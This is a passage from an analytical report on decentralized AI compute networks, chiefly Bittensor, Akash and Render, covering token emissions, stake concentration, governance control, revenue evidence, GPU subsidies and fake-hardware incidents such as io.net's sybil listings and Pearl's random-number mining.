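The midpoint has already changed. Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* lists it as 1.339% on the day the gate began, level with the share of the 18th-ranked subnet. By default, it is now the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet, which was about 0.79% in Bittensor's model using August prices. Before the final scaling, a subnet with a 1% share would have kept 29% of that share under the first midpoint and would keep 67% under the second.

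### The halving

Bittensor caps the supply of TAO at 21 million. It halves the rate at which it creates new TAO when half the total has been issued, again when half the remainder has, and so on. The first halving, in mid-December 2025, reduced new TAO from 1 to 0.5 per block, or from 7,200 to 3,600 a day. Weiss (2025) reported it on 15 December in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*.

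The next halving will happen when the total TAO in issue reaches 15.75 million. The total was about 11.2 million in Bittensor's August figures, so at 3,600 TAO a day, the network would get there in early 2030. It may take longer, because the network subtracts TAO spent on fees and miner registration from the total and can issue it again.

### Why emissions aren't customer payments

None of the formulas above includes sales to customers. Whether or not a subnet has customers, it can earn emissions if people buy its token and lose them if people sell it. Sales to customers may influence the token's price indirectly, since investors might buy the token of a successful subnet, or the subnet's operator might use customers' money to buy it. But the price also responds to emissions.

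Maymin, who discloses that he co-owns a project on Bittensor, found evidence of this in 406 days of token prices. The smallest third of subnets by market value outperformed the largest third by an average of 1.01% a day. He argues that participants who put their rewards back into a small pool raise its price more than they would in a large one. If so, halving emissions should roughly halve the gap, and the gap fell from 1.17% to 0.51% a day after emissions halved in December 2025. The sample is short and other things changed during those months, but the result suggests that a rising token price is weak evidence that a subnet has paying customers.

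Miners receive emissions as subnet tokens, which they have to sell to get cash. In Bittensor's August figures, Targon (subnet 4) paid out one token per block, or 7,200 a day. Its miners received 41% of these, about 2,950 tokens, worth roughly 167 TAO at the market price of 0.0566 TAO each. At $250 per TAO, the price CoinGape gives for October, that would be about $42,000 a day for all of Targon's miners. A miner with 1% of the total score would get about $420 a day if it could sell its tokens at that price.

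The network assigned Targon 0.0377 TAO per block, but this TAO didn't go to miners. The network put 0.0080 TAO into the trading pool along with new Targon tokens and spent the other 0.0297 TAO buying Targon tokens from the pool. This bought about half a Targon token per block, while the subnet paid out one per block in rewards. If everyone sold their rewards immediately, other buyers would have to take about half of them, or the price would fall. Miners who pay for electricity in dollars therefore depend on other people being willing to hold the token.

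A proposal called Gamma would let subnets use part of their emissions to buy computing, inference and storage from other subnets, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). This could make it harder to tell emissions from sales, because the selling subnet would have a real customer that was paying with the network's own subsidy.

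### Buying inference from Chutes

Chutes, subnet 64, runs open-weight models and sells their outputs. According to Taostats, its share of Bittensor's emissions on 27 July 2026 was about 16.6%, or roughly 600 of the 3,600 TAO created each day.

Buyers can use Chutes without TAO or a Bittensor wallet, for example through OpenRouter. An OpenRouter customer opens an account, buys credit in dollars and sends requests. Customers can also pay OpenRouter in crypto, as Qu and colleagues noted. BTC-ECHO cites a report by the asset manager Grayscale that ranked Chutes as the leading inference provider on OpenRouter, although Grayscale sells a Bittensor investment product and has an interest in the network's success.

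Chutes also sells directly through its own website and API. In 2025, customers could pay by card or send TAO to a deposit address, but they needed an account and an access key either way. An agent could pay in TAO without a bank card, but Chutes could still close its account. Anonymity on Bittensor is more useful to miners, who can join with a cryptographic key, than to buyers.

Agents may eventually be able to pay without accounts. TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes* mentions growing support on Bittensor for x402, a standard that lets a program attach a stablecoin payment to a single web request. A seller that accepted x402 could serve an unfamiliar agent as long as the payment arrived.

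When a customer sends Chutes a request, a miner's graphics card runs the model and returns the answer. The customer pays OpenRouter or Chutes, and under Bittensor's rules none of that money goes to the miner. TAO Daily reports that Chutes scores miners on how much inference they deliver and requires proof that they are using a trusted execution environment. At the end of the round, Yuma Consensus converts those scores into Chutes tokens, which the miner can keep or sell.

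Emissions may cover part of the miners' costs and let Chutes sell inference for less than it costs to provide. *Bittensor and TAO*, a critical blog post, argues that subnets' verifiable outside income is far smaller than the subsidy they receive. An agent whose budget depends on these low prices is exposed to the subnet token's price even if it never owns the token. If the token's price falls far enough, miners may switch off their machines, and Chutes would have to raise its prices or serve fewer requests.

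## Who controls the networks: evidence from ledgers and governance records

Anyone who holds most of the stake on a Bittensor subnet can capture most of its rewards. The ledger lists every wallet's stake, so outsiders can check whether anyone holds that much, though the result depends a good deal on how they measure it.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose five wallets hold 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a subnet's stake.

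The Gini coefficient here is 0.36. This measure, which economists use for income inequality, is the average difference between all pairs of holdings divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one of many wallets holds everything.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared shares: 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.285. Dividing 1 by 0.285 gives about 3.5, the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same score.

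The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of wallets that together hold more than half. Here it is two, since the two largest wallets hold 70%.

Now add 95 empty wallets to the list. Nobody has gained or lost any power, but some of the figures change dramatically:

| Measure | Five wallets | With 95 empty wallets added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| HHI | 0.285 | 0.285 |
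| Smallest majority | 2 wallets | 2 wallets |
| Smallest majority as a share of all wallets | 40% | 2% |

The Gini coefficient can also miss real differences. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) notes that it is zero whether one owner holds everything or two or four owners hold equal shares. The paper adds that the Nakamoto coefficient only makes sense where some threshold gives control, and that it ignores how the remaining holdings are divided. Half the stake does give control of a Bittensor subnet, so the Nakamoto coefficient is suitable there.

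### What Lui and Sun found

Lui and Sun collected 6,664,830 daily records from all 64 subnets active at the time, covering 121,567 wallets between 20 March 2023 and 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together reach 51% of the stake.

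Rewards were less concentrated. The top 1% received a median of about 24% of rewards. The average Gini coefficient was 0.53 for miners' rewards and 0.98 for validators' rewards. The correlation between stake and rewards was 0.80–0.95 for validators, as expected, because Yuma Consensus multiplies their scores by their stake.

The percentages probably make control look more concentrated than it was. At 256 places each, 64 subnets have room for 16,384 participants, far fewer than the 121,567 wallets in the data. The average wallet appears in about 55 daily records over 695 days. Most of these wallets must have come and gone, and a departed wallet raises the Gini coefficient much as an empty one does. Some subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets in total, so 1% of them would be 100 to 200 wallets, a fairly large group to coordinate.

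The HHI avoids this problem. Its median across subnets was 0.089, the score that about 11 equal wallets would produce, and any six of those would have a majority. Lui and Sun list the older American cut-offs, under which anything below 0.15 is "unconcentrated". Their average of 0.138 falls below that cut-off but counts as moderately concentrated under the stricter 2023 thresholds, which *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies to other crypto tokens. Neither set of cut-offs helps much here, because regulators wrote them for companies competing for customers. A market with 11 equal companies may be healthy, but a payment system that six wallets can capture is not, so Lui and Sun's main conclusion holds despite the problem with their percentages.

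However, counting wallets as people can mislead in either direction. An investor with dozens of wallets makes control look more dispersed than it is, while a validator that represents many investors makes it look more concentrated. CVJ.CH, a Swiss crypto news site, reports that BitGo, Copper and Crypto.com, which look after other people's tokens, all stake through a validator run by the investment company Yuma. Such errors can be large. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* traced an apparent sixfold gap in ownership concentration between two tokens, LINK and UNI, to the amount of its own supply that each project held.

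Whoever holds a majority of the stake on a Bittensor subnet can capture its rewards but can't rewrite anyone's payments, because stakeholders don't maintain Bittensor's ledger. Lui and Sun therefore go too far when they compare such a majority to a "51% attack" on Bitcoin, in which the attacker can block or reverse transactions.

As a remedy, they propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could avoid the cap by spreading the same stake over more wallets. The limited number of validator places would make this more expensive but would not prevent it.

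Both authors work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI project, and may have an interest in finding faults in Bittensor. Their data come from a public ledger, so others can repeat the calculations.

### What subnet tokens changed

The study ends the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, which now count towards a majority alongside TAO.

According to Bittensor's *Releases*, a list of network upgrades, nearly half of all TAO is staked on "root", where holders back a validator without choosing a subnet. At the 18% rate that applies to TAO, this stake of roughly 5.5 million has a combined weight of about 1 million in any subnet where all the root validators take part. A new subnet that pays out 7,200 of its own tokens a day takes about four and a half months to issue 1 million. The large TAO validators can therefore dominate a young subnet, but holders of its own token can outweigh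 them later. Lui and Sun had already found that stake was most concentrated in new subnets, with the HHI levelling off near 0.08 after six months.

An outsider can also try to buy a majority, but the trading pools Maymin describes make this expensive. Buying half of the subnet tokens in a pool costs as much TAO as the pool held at the start and quadruples the price. Most owners keep their tokens outside the pool, so even that purchase may not be nearly enough for control.

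Later measurements of validators are much weaker than Lui and Sun's. FlowSniper Research, a small website that analyses Bittensor's ledger, found that a few validators ranked among the top five by returns on most subnets, but a validator's returns aren't the same as its share of the stake.

In June 2026 FlowSniper also warned about a proposal for root validators to buy baskets of subnet tokens with their dividends. Those purchases raise token prices, so the validators would gain influence over which subnets the network funds. Bittensor introduced the baskets in July and in August let validators choose their contents, with no more than one-sixteenth of a basket in any one subnet. Even with this cap, several large validators could favour the same group of subnets.

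### Two keys out of three

Bittensor's ledger runs on proof of authority, meaning that only approved computers may add blocks. A single organization operates these computers, though sources differ on which one. Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a standardized disclosure on the project, names the Rao Foundation, while CVJ.CH names the Opentensor Foundation. Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor, led Opentensor until February 2026 and is now a core developer at Rao.

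Three Opentensor employees, known as the Triumvirate, hold the keys that can pause or upgrade the blockchain, and any two of them can do so together. The Nakamoto coefficient for Bittensor's rules is therefore two, or arguably one, since all three have the same employer. The foundation hasn't published their names.

Bittensor's older documentation describes another check, a Senate of large validators whose majority had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that the developers have removed the Senate's code and that token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Many descriptions of the network are out of date on this point. CVJ.CH still described a 12-seat Senate in March 2026, and Blockworks' disclosure lists Senate members in one part but explains in another that no Senate exists.

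The Triumvirate uses its power often. Bittensor lists about a dozen upgrades between July and October 2026, including the gate that moved new TAO towards the leading subnets. Some upgrades affected who could own a subnet. Under a system called Conviction, people who lock up enough of a subnet's tokens can contest its ownership. The system went live in May after what TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* describes as weeks of debate. An upgrade in August changed how the chain calculates the threshold, which made takeovers cheaper, and the next upgrade made them more expensive again. Both changes came within a month, and neither was put to a vote.

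### The halt of July 2024

The foundation has also stopped the ledger altogether. In May 2024 somebody uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The fake version stole the private keys of people who installed and used it. On 2 July the thief began emptying their wallets, eventually taking about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million.

The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline. The thefts began at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and staff noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. By 7:41 they had put the validators behind a firewall, which cut off every other computer and halted all transactions. When The Block published its article two days later, transactions had been halted for about 35 hours.

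The halt may well have saved some victims' money, and the thief hadn't broken the blockchain itself. But the halt affected every holder of TAO, including people who had never installed the fake software. An agent that needed to sell TAO that day to pay a hosting bill would have had to wait for the foundation to end the halt. This shows that Bittensor fails the Minimum Decentralization Test of Ovezik and colleagues at the level of the ledger.

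### Decentralizing later

Steeves, nicknamed "Const", doesn't dispute much of this. In an essay summarized in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he concedes that Bittensor isn't decentralized in the way Bitcoin is. He argues that giving up control too early would lock in a mediocre design, and that Bitcoin's creator ran Bitcoin centrally for two and a half years before giving up control.

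The first argument has some merit. Bittensor's rule for dividing new TAO was easy to exploit from November 2025, and a small team could replace it faster than thousands of token holders could by voting. The comparison with Bitcoin is less persuasive. Anyone could add blocks to Bitcoin's ledger from the beginning, but only approved machines can add them to Bittensor's, even now. Bittensor also launched in January 2021, so it has already had more than twice as long.

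The intended replacement is a two-stage procedure, which Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it, and two of its three members must agree.
2. Up to 32 reviewers can then object. Sixteen seats go to the largest root stakeholders and 16 to the owners of subnets with the highest token prices, with new selections every 60 days. The review lasts between 24 and 48 hours.

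To cancel the change, at least 51% of the reviewers must object within two days. That means 17 objections if a different person holds each of the 32 seats. If the reviewers do nothing, the change takes effect. If at least 75% vote in favour, it takes effect immediately.

This would check the Triumvirate's power, but only partly. The reviewers can't propose anything, and the Triumvirate can block any change, including one that would replace its own members. The second stage has no effect until people occupy the review seats. A large investor might also occupy several stakeholder seats by splitting its holding among wallets, since seats go to keys and the chain doesn't identify their owners.

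Bittensor missed its summer 2026 target for handing over governance. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves had promised Conviction within three days and blockchain governance "this summer", after which the Opentensor Foundation would dissolve. Conviction arrived that month, but on 11 June Taostats' *Governance* (2026) reported that the governance code was unfinished and hadn't reached even the developers' test network. In August, Bittensor's plan still carried a warning that the system wasn't live, and the list of releases through October doesn't include it, even among the upcoming ones.

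Blockworks reports that Bittensor intends to move within about a year to proof of stake, in which validators chosen by token holders would keep the ledger. It also reports that Steeves aims for full decentralization by around December 2027. Under Bittensor's roadmap, the foundation must hand over the ledger, the upgrade keys and governance together, so a delay to any of them could delay the rest.

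### Akash's voters and providers

Akash token holders vote on software upgrades and spending in proportion to their stake. Bittensor token holders lack these powers, and equivalent upgrades there needed two signatures. According to NodeStake, a company that runs validators, Akash's recent proposals 315 to 323 all passed. They included two software upgrades, several rounds of engineering funds, payments to help keep graphics cards on the network, and a change to the inflation of AKT, Akash's token.

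Nine approvals in a row could mean that Akash's developers settle disagreements before calling a vote, or that a few large holders decide everything. The large majority for the move to Solana leaves the same uncertainty, since the vote counted tokens and a handful of people may own most of them.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) finds that staking and delegation, which projects introduced to improve security or participation, systematically concentrate voting power. Akash uses both. Only staked tokens count in its votes, and a validator votes with the stake of any backer who doesn't vote personally. If most small holders ignore a proposal, the largest validators may decide it with tokens that others have delegated to them. This inference is based on Akash's design, and confirming it would require a count of Akash's votes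 by validator.

The supply of machines is small. In November 2024, Akash Network's website listed 73 active providers with 645 graphics cards, an average of nearly nine each. A later review by Nanos and colleagues described "a supposed 64 active providers". Own Your Mind, an anonymous rating site, also describes a decline during 2025.

Even an accurate count of providers gives little information about who owns the cards. If the 73 providers had equal shares, the HHI would be 0.014. If one provider had 573 cards and the other 72 had one each, it would be 0.79. The website would show the same totals in both cases, but in the second, buyers would lose access to 573 of the 645 cards if the largest provider closed.

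Two of Akash's projects could change the balance in opposite directions. Homenode should bring in more small providers. Starcluster, according to Own Your Mind, would put network-owned machines in professional data centres, where vetted operators would manage them. Those machines may be more reliable than a home gaming computer, but buyers who used them would depend on whoever vets the operators.

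### Render's divided control

Render's token is on Solana, not on a blockchain that Render maintains, so neither the Render Network Foundation nor OTOY can halt the ledger as Opentensor did.

However, a vote alone can't change the service. If token holders approved something that OTOY opposed, they would still need OTOY's cooperation or a replacement for its software and customer accounts.

Concentration among Render's node operators is hard to judge from outside. Akash's blockchain records which provider won each lease, so a researcher could calculate each provider's share of leases. Render has no public auction to count, though payments to operators could give a rough estimate of each operator's share.

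| Question | Bittensor | Akash | Render |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the ledger? | Approved computers run by one foundation | About 100 operators, with a move to Solana planned | Solana's validators |
| Who can change the rules? | Any two of three Opentensor employees | Token holders, in proportion to stake; how many people hold a majority is unclear | Token holders, through the foundation's votes, but OTOY controls important software |
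| Who owns the machines? | Miners on each subnet, whose keys don't reveal common owners | 64–73 providers in the counts above; their shares are unclear | Independent node operators; their shares are unclear |
| Who runs the shop front? | Separate businesses, such as Chutes and OpenRouter | Akash runs Console, but buyers can use the command line or their own copy of Console Air | OTOY, whose account rendering customers need |

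## How much the networks are used: evidence from payments and traffic

Akash's blockchain records what buyers pay for their leases, which makes Akash easier to check than Bittensor or Render. In the first quarter of 2026, buyers' spending on leases fell by 45%, even though the number of new leases rose by 27% and the market value of all AKT, Akash's token, rose by about a quarter. These figures come from a quarterly report by the crypto research firm Messari, as summarized in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*.

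### From market value to paid bills

Common measures of a network's use differ greatly in what they prove. The table starts with the weakest.

| Measure | Akash, first quarter of 2026 | What could raise it without new customers |
|---|---:|---|
| Market value of the token | $131 million | Investors' hopes |
| Graphics cards listed | 334 | Subsidies to owners |
| New leases | 43,540 | Free trials and very small jobs |
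| Text tokens served | 1.7 billion a day | Free or heavily discounted models |
| Money paid for leases | $253,250 | Spending by the network's own developers |

Even the last measure isn't quite the one we want, which is money paid by outside customers.

Leases are a poor guide to usage because a week on an H100 and an hour on a tiny server each count as one. Some leases are also free. Javed reports in *2025 Year in Review* that Akash has given new customers $100 of trial credit since September 2025 and closes trial deployments after 24 hours. A trial customer who wants to continue has to open another lease. Revenue per new lease fell from about $25 in 2025 to less than $6 in early 2026.

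Requests for machines are an even weaker measure of use, because a request leads to computing only if it becomes a lease. Javed reports that buyers created 3.1 million of these requests, called deployments, in 2025, up 466%. New leases rose by only 2.2%, to 126,025, or one for every 25 requests, compared with one for every four or five the year before. Javed takes the rise in requests as a sign of AI agents renting machines for brief tasks, but the same review mentions a spam attack on the network in March 2025, which may explain some of the rise.

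Claims about utilization, the share of capacity in use, vary just as widely. Greg Osuri, Akash's founder, claimed about 70% in a talk listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, and Javed gives 60% for graphics cards. Messari reports 33.7% for early 2026, although its own averages (84 of 334 cards in use) give 25%. Utilization can also rise while a network shrinks. Buyers used 21% fewer ordinary processors on Akash that quarter, but their utilization rose from 17.7% to 26.1% because providers withdrew nearly half the supply.

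### What buyers have paid Akash

Javed's report on the first quarter of 2026 gives Akash's compute spending as $5 million but describes the figure in two ways. The summary says Akash crossed "$5 million in all-time compute spend", while the main text says it reached "an all-time high of $5 million" in the first 90 days of the year. Crouton Digital, a company that writes about AKT, took this to mean that customers spent $5 million in 90 days.

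The $5 million spent on Akash is the total since the network began. The 2025 review lists spending of $1.38 million in 2024 and $3.15 million in 2025. Adding Messari's figure of $0.25 million for early 2026 brings the sum to about $4.8 million, which leaves about $0.2 million for the years before 2024.

The 2025 total combines 1.94 million AKT with $0.81 million in USDC, which implies an average price of about $1.21 per AKT. The same calculation for 2024 gives $3.21. Javed reports that AKT spending grew by 467%, but much of that growth came from the token's falling price, since buyers needed more AKT to pay the same dollar amount. Measured in dollars, payments in AKT roughly doubled.

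Secondary websites give two much larger figures, $3.36 million a month (about $40 million a year) and $172 million a year. Neither can be right. If all 334 cards had been H100s, rented every hour of the year at Akash's average price of $2.73 an hour, they would have brought in $8 million. On the same generous assumptions, the 1,000 cards that Akash advertised for 2025 would have brought in $24 million.

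Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) gives a more recent figure than Messari's. Overclock Labs, the company whose team develops Akash, supplied the figures and used them to support a request for a management fee. The table converts all these totals to daily averages.

| Period | Paid per day | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| 2024 | $3,783 | Javed |
| January–September 2025 | $9,869 | Javed's annual total minus Messari's fourth quarter |
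| October–December 2025 | $5,006 | Messari |
| January–March 2026 | $2,814 | Messari |
| May 2026 | $4,950 | Overclock Labs, possibly for subsidized cards only |

If Javed and Messari count the same payments, daily spending fell by about 70% between most of 2025 and early 2026, then partly recovered. That is hard to reconcile with Javed's claim that Akash entered 2026 after its "strongest quarter of native network activity on record". Her claim may be true if she is counting payments in AKT, whose price was very low by then.

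### Subsidies and the case for building supply first

Akash has a fund called the community pool, and token holders vote on how to spend it. The pool pays owners of data-centre GPUs for a fixed term. Overclock collects what customers pay to rent those GPUs and returns it to the pool, minus expenses.

Defenders of these subsidies argue that supply has to come first. A company that needs a hundred H100s won't wait for owners to offer them one by one, and Nanos and colleagues' failure to rent even one H200 suggests that a market without supply loses customers quickly. Akash Network's *Proposal to increase Community Pool Tax* (2025) credits the first two rounds of subsidies with much of the network's growth. During the first round, daily revenue rose from $1,200 in February 2024 to a peak of $5,000 on 21 August, according to Overclock Labs' *Provider Incentives Pilot 2 (PIP02) for GPUs*.

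However, Overclock attributes that rise partly to models that people could use for free on AkashChat, so someone other than those users must have paid for the graphics cards. In a later request, *Akash Support Services*, Overclock Labs asks the community pool to cover AkashChat's infrastructure costs. Some of Akash's recorded revenue may therefore be its own money paid back to it, and the totals don't separate this from payments by outsiders.

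For the second round, Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* lists commitments of $10.3 million for 808 cards, with terms averaging about nine months for the 456 H100s and a year for the rest. Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5* reports that customers used these cards 56–62% of the time between December 2024 and November 2025, a respectable rate that may be the source of the 60% in Akash's publicity. But customers spent $3.15 million on the entire network in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to the subsidized cards, the pool would have recovered less than a third of its commitment.

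Many of the contracts were ending around the turn of the year, which allows a better test of the defenders' argument. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the number of cards on Akash fell by 57.5% and the number in use fell by 57.4%, so utilization barely changed. If the subsidies had won Akash committed customers, some of them should have moved to the remaining cards and raised utilization. Instead, the customers seem to have left with the hardware, perhaps because someone training a model on H100s has no use for a gaming card.

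The third round looks better. Overclock moved money from planned 12-month contracts for newer cards to keep 120 older ones, at a cost of $1.67 million a year, or $4,566 a day. If the $4,950 a day in May came from these cards, customers were paying slightly more than the pool was. In February they had paid only half the cost. This comparison is uncertain because Overclock calls the $4,950 "network gross revenue" but presents it as the result for the subsidized cards.

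Higher prices may explain much of that improvement. Between February and May, revenue more than doubled while utilization rose by about a fifth, from 59% to 72%, so the rest of the revenue growth must have come from higher rental prices or additional cards. The management fee would take 10% of revenue from ordinary rentals and 30% from reserved ones. Even at 10%, the pool would have received $4,455 a day in May, slightly less than it was paying.

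The pool pays for support work as well as graphics cards. Overclock Labs' *AEP Support Services* (2026) budgets $968,535 for this work over two quarters, including trial credits. Customers paid $713,760 for leases in the same period.

To confirm the defenders' case, Akash would have to show that customers stay at full market prices after the pool's subsidies end. It would also have to separate those customers' payments from trial credits and Overclock's own spending. In its proposal, Akash Network promises quarterly reports on the subsidized cards' revenue, fees and utilization. These would help, but a total that included AkashChat's bills still wouldn't show whether the defenders are right.

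### What 1.7 billion text tokens are worth

AkashML, Akash's inference service, was processing 1.7 billion text tokens a day on OpenRouter in early 2026, according to Javed. At an average price of $0.50 per million, that is $850 a day.

The price is an assumption. Javed's 2025 review puts AkashML's prices at $2–4 per million tokens, which would mean revenue of $3,400–6,800 a day. The whole Akash network took in only $2,814 a day from leases that quarter. AkashML could have earned more than that, because an inference service can charge more than it pays for hardware, but it seems more likely that most of the traffic was priced lower. Buyers usually send a model far more text than they receive, and sellers charge less for input than for output.

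Traffic grew in the spring. Index.vn, which reposted an article from AMBCrypto (2026), a crypto news site, reports almost 120 billion text tokens for April, or about 4 billion a day. At $0.50 per million tokens, that comes to $60,000. AMBCrypto's original headline gives 5 billion a day, but the article then describes a surge in "token trading volume", apparently confusing the text a model processes with the coins investors trade.

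The number of text tokens a service processes is good evidence of use, and a service that processes billions a day clearly works for some users. Token counts are much weaker evidence of income, because income from the same traffic can vary tenfold depending on the model.

### Bittensor's emissions against its sales

The 3,600 TAO that Bittensor creates each day as a subsidy were worth $1.24 million in March 2026, when the token's price was about $345, and $900,000 in October, when it was $250. The subsidy's dollar value fell by more than a quarter because of the token's price, not because of any change in the subnets' customers.

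The other half of the comparison is much harder to find. Customers of Chutes, the Bittensor subnet that sells inference, pay OpenRouter or Chutes itself, so nobody can add up their payments from the blockchain the way Messari does for Akash. A subnet's operator might spend customers' money on the subnet's token, but on the ledger that purchase would look the same as an investor's. Any revenue figure therefore depends on the seller's own accounts.

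Chutes's share of the network's emissions in late July was about 600 TAO a day, which would be worth roughly $150,000 at the October price. To earn the same amount from customers at $0.50 per million text tokens, Chutes would need to sell about 300 billion tokens a day, some 75 times AkashML's traffic in April.

This overstates the cash Chutes receives, because the new TAO goes into the market for its token, not to its miners. Still, the sales needed to match the subsidy are so large that anyone who claims Chutes supports itself should publish its income. The total income for all the subnets should be published too, excluding payments between subnets.

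### Render and the conventional clouds

Own Your Mind estimates Render's 2025 revenue at about $1 million, based on the tokens destroyed when customers paid. It also gives market values of $696 million for Render's token, RENDER, and $100 million for Akash's token, AKT. Market value was therefore nearly 700 times annual revenue for Render and about 32 times for Akash. By these figures, Akash was used more than Render in terms of customer spending, despite its lower market value.

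The number of tokens destroyed doesn't show how many jobs Render completed or what they were. An animation studio and an AI company that each spend $100 destroy the same number of tokens if the token price is the same. Measuring Render's AI business would require separate accounts for the rendering service and the newer network for general computing. The $1 million is best read as a combined figure for both.

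Conventional companies earn far more. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026), a report from an investment firm, puts Together AI's annual recurring revenue above $1 billion. Together AI rents out graphics cards and sells the outputs of open-weight models, so it competes directly with Akash and Chutes. At that rate, it takes in as much in 2.25 hours as Akash's providers did in the first quarter of 2026. Recurring revenue projects current sales over a full year and isn't audited income, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close.

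Amazon reported 2024 sales of $107.6 billion for its cloud business, AWS. Akash's total that year was $1.38 million, which is about what AWS sold every seven minutes. Most of AWS's business has nothing to do with AI.

An agent that needs only one modest server can still use Akash, even though the market is small. But the agent would lose that server if its provider left, and the number of providers fell from 63 to 58 in early 2026.

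### Busy graphics cards without AI customers

Graphics cards can also be busy with work that nobody wants. Pearl is a blockchain that rewards people with its token, PRL, for multiplying large tables of numbers, the basic operation in AI models. It markets this as "proof of useful work", and Together AI has endorsed the idea that the same calculation can run a model and earn PRL.

The network checks that a miner has multiplied the numbers correctly, but not where the numbers came from. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, wrote a mining program that used random numbers, ran it on rented cards and had 44 results accepted by a mining pool, a group of miners that shares rewards. The most popular mining program also seemed to run no AI model. It contained no recognizable inference code and used 2.7–3.7 GB of memory, while a model of comparable size would have needed at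 least 16 GB.

The evidence does not fully support Basu's conclusion that the entire network, equivalent to about 320,000 graphics cards, "produces zero useful AI computation". The survey covered 8,012 machines from one pool with about a fifth of the network's computing power, and searching a program for telltale words can miss disguised code. But miners have little reason to run a model when random numbers earn the same reward, and Basu estimates that running one would slow them down by 10–30%.

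The more important result is the effect on other people who rent graphics cards. Basu used price records from vast.ai, an ordinary rental marketplace. After Pearl launched and its miners arrived, the price of budget cards there rose by 38% and their utilization rose from 57% to 94%. The price of data-centre cards, which miners used less, rose by 15%. Basu treats that 15% as the effect of general demand for AI and attributes the remaining 23 percentage points of the budget-card increase to Pearl. For a researcher who rented a budget card for 100 hours a month, the bill would have risen from $15 to $21.

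The timing supports Basu. The rent for an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months, then almost doubled within two weeks of the popular mining program's release on 15 May. The 23 points are much less certain. They depend on the assumption that prices for cheap and expensive cards would have risen together without Pearl. But Basu's own figures suggest that mining on an H100 was slightly profitable, so Pearl may have raised data-centre prices too. The preprint is also careless in places. It gives the return from mining on an RTX 3090 as both −1% and −72%, apparently because Basu used two different prices for PRL.

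A self-funding agent's hosting bill could jump because speculators have taken an interest in an unrelated token. Pearl also makes Akash's recovery harder to interpret, since Overclock's figures for May cover the weeks when miners were renting cards elsewhere. Akash's customers can run any program, so a miner's payment would look the same as an AI company's.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, one of its leading models, which gave customers a reason to look for AI that no single company could withdraw. If decentralized markets meet a real need, their use should have increased afterward.

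Nothing in the available records shows that it did. Indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investment blog, counted 119 graphics cards in use out of 249 on 23 June. This was more than Messari's average of 84 for the first quarter, but Akash's revenue had already recovered in May, and a count from one day can't show a change. Overclock's projection that revenue would reach $7,500 a day in June was based on spending in late May. Any reaction from investors seems to have been brief, since AKT lost 8.4% in the 30 days to 23 June.

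A proper test would follow the same open-weight models at several sellers on OpenRouter for a few weeks before and after the suspension. If traffic rose at Chutes and AkashML but not at conventional companies such as Together AI, customers probably wanted a decentralized supplier. If it rose equally everywhere, they wanted a replacement model and cared little who ran it. Graphics-card leases would respond more slowly, because a customer who loses access to a model can switch to another in minutes but needs longer to set up their own.

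## Whether buyers get what they pay for: technical tests

The ledger can show that a buyer paid for an H100 GPU, but not that the provider delivered one. An anonymous provider can list a GPU it doesn't own, answer with a smaller model than the one it sold, or read whatever the buyer runs on its machine. A company could sue a cloud supplier it caught doing this, but an AI agent has no legal standing and often wouldn't know who the provider was.

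How much an agent can lose depends on how the provider cheats. An agent on Akash that takes ten minutes to discover that the gaming card it rents for $0.36 an hour is fake can close the lease and lose only about six cents plus fees. A swapped model can go unnoticed for months. A provider that copies the agent's wallet key can take all its money at once.

### Fake graphics cards

In April 2024, people were connecting graphics cards to io.net in the hope of receiving the new token it planned to give early participants. Critics doubted that io.net had as many cards as it advertised. Ahmad Shadid, its founder and then chief executive, blamed an attack. His team had seen about 1.8 million fake cards trying to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping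 for airdrop* reports that some people had used virtual cards, while others had exploited leaked user IDs to display fake machines on io.net's public list.

After a security update, the number of active cards fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*. Some of the other 590,000 may have been real, because owners of real cards had to restart and update their software before they could reconnect. There is also reason to doubt Shadid's account, because he had a strong interest in blaming outsiders.

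The fakes appeared because io.net was rewarding suppliers for hardware that no customer had rented yet. A fake listing on Akash normally earns nothing until somebody rents it, and the buyer can then test the hardware.

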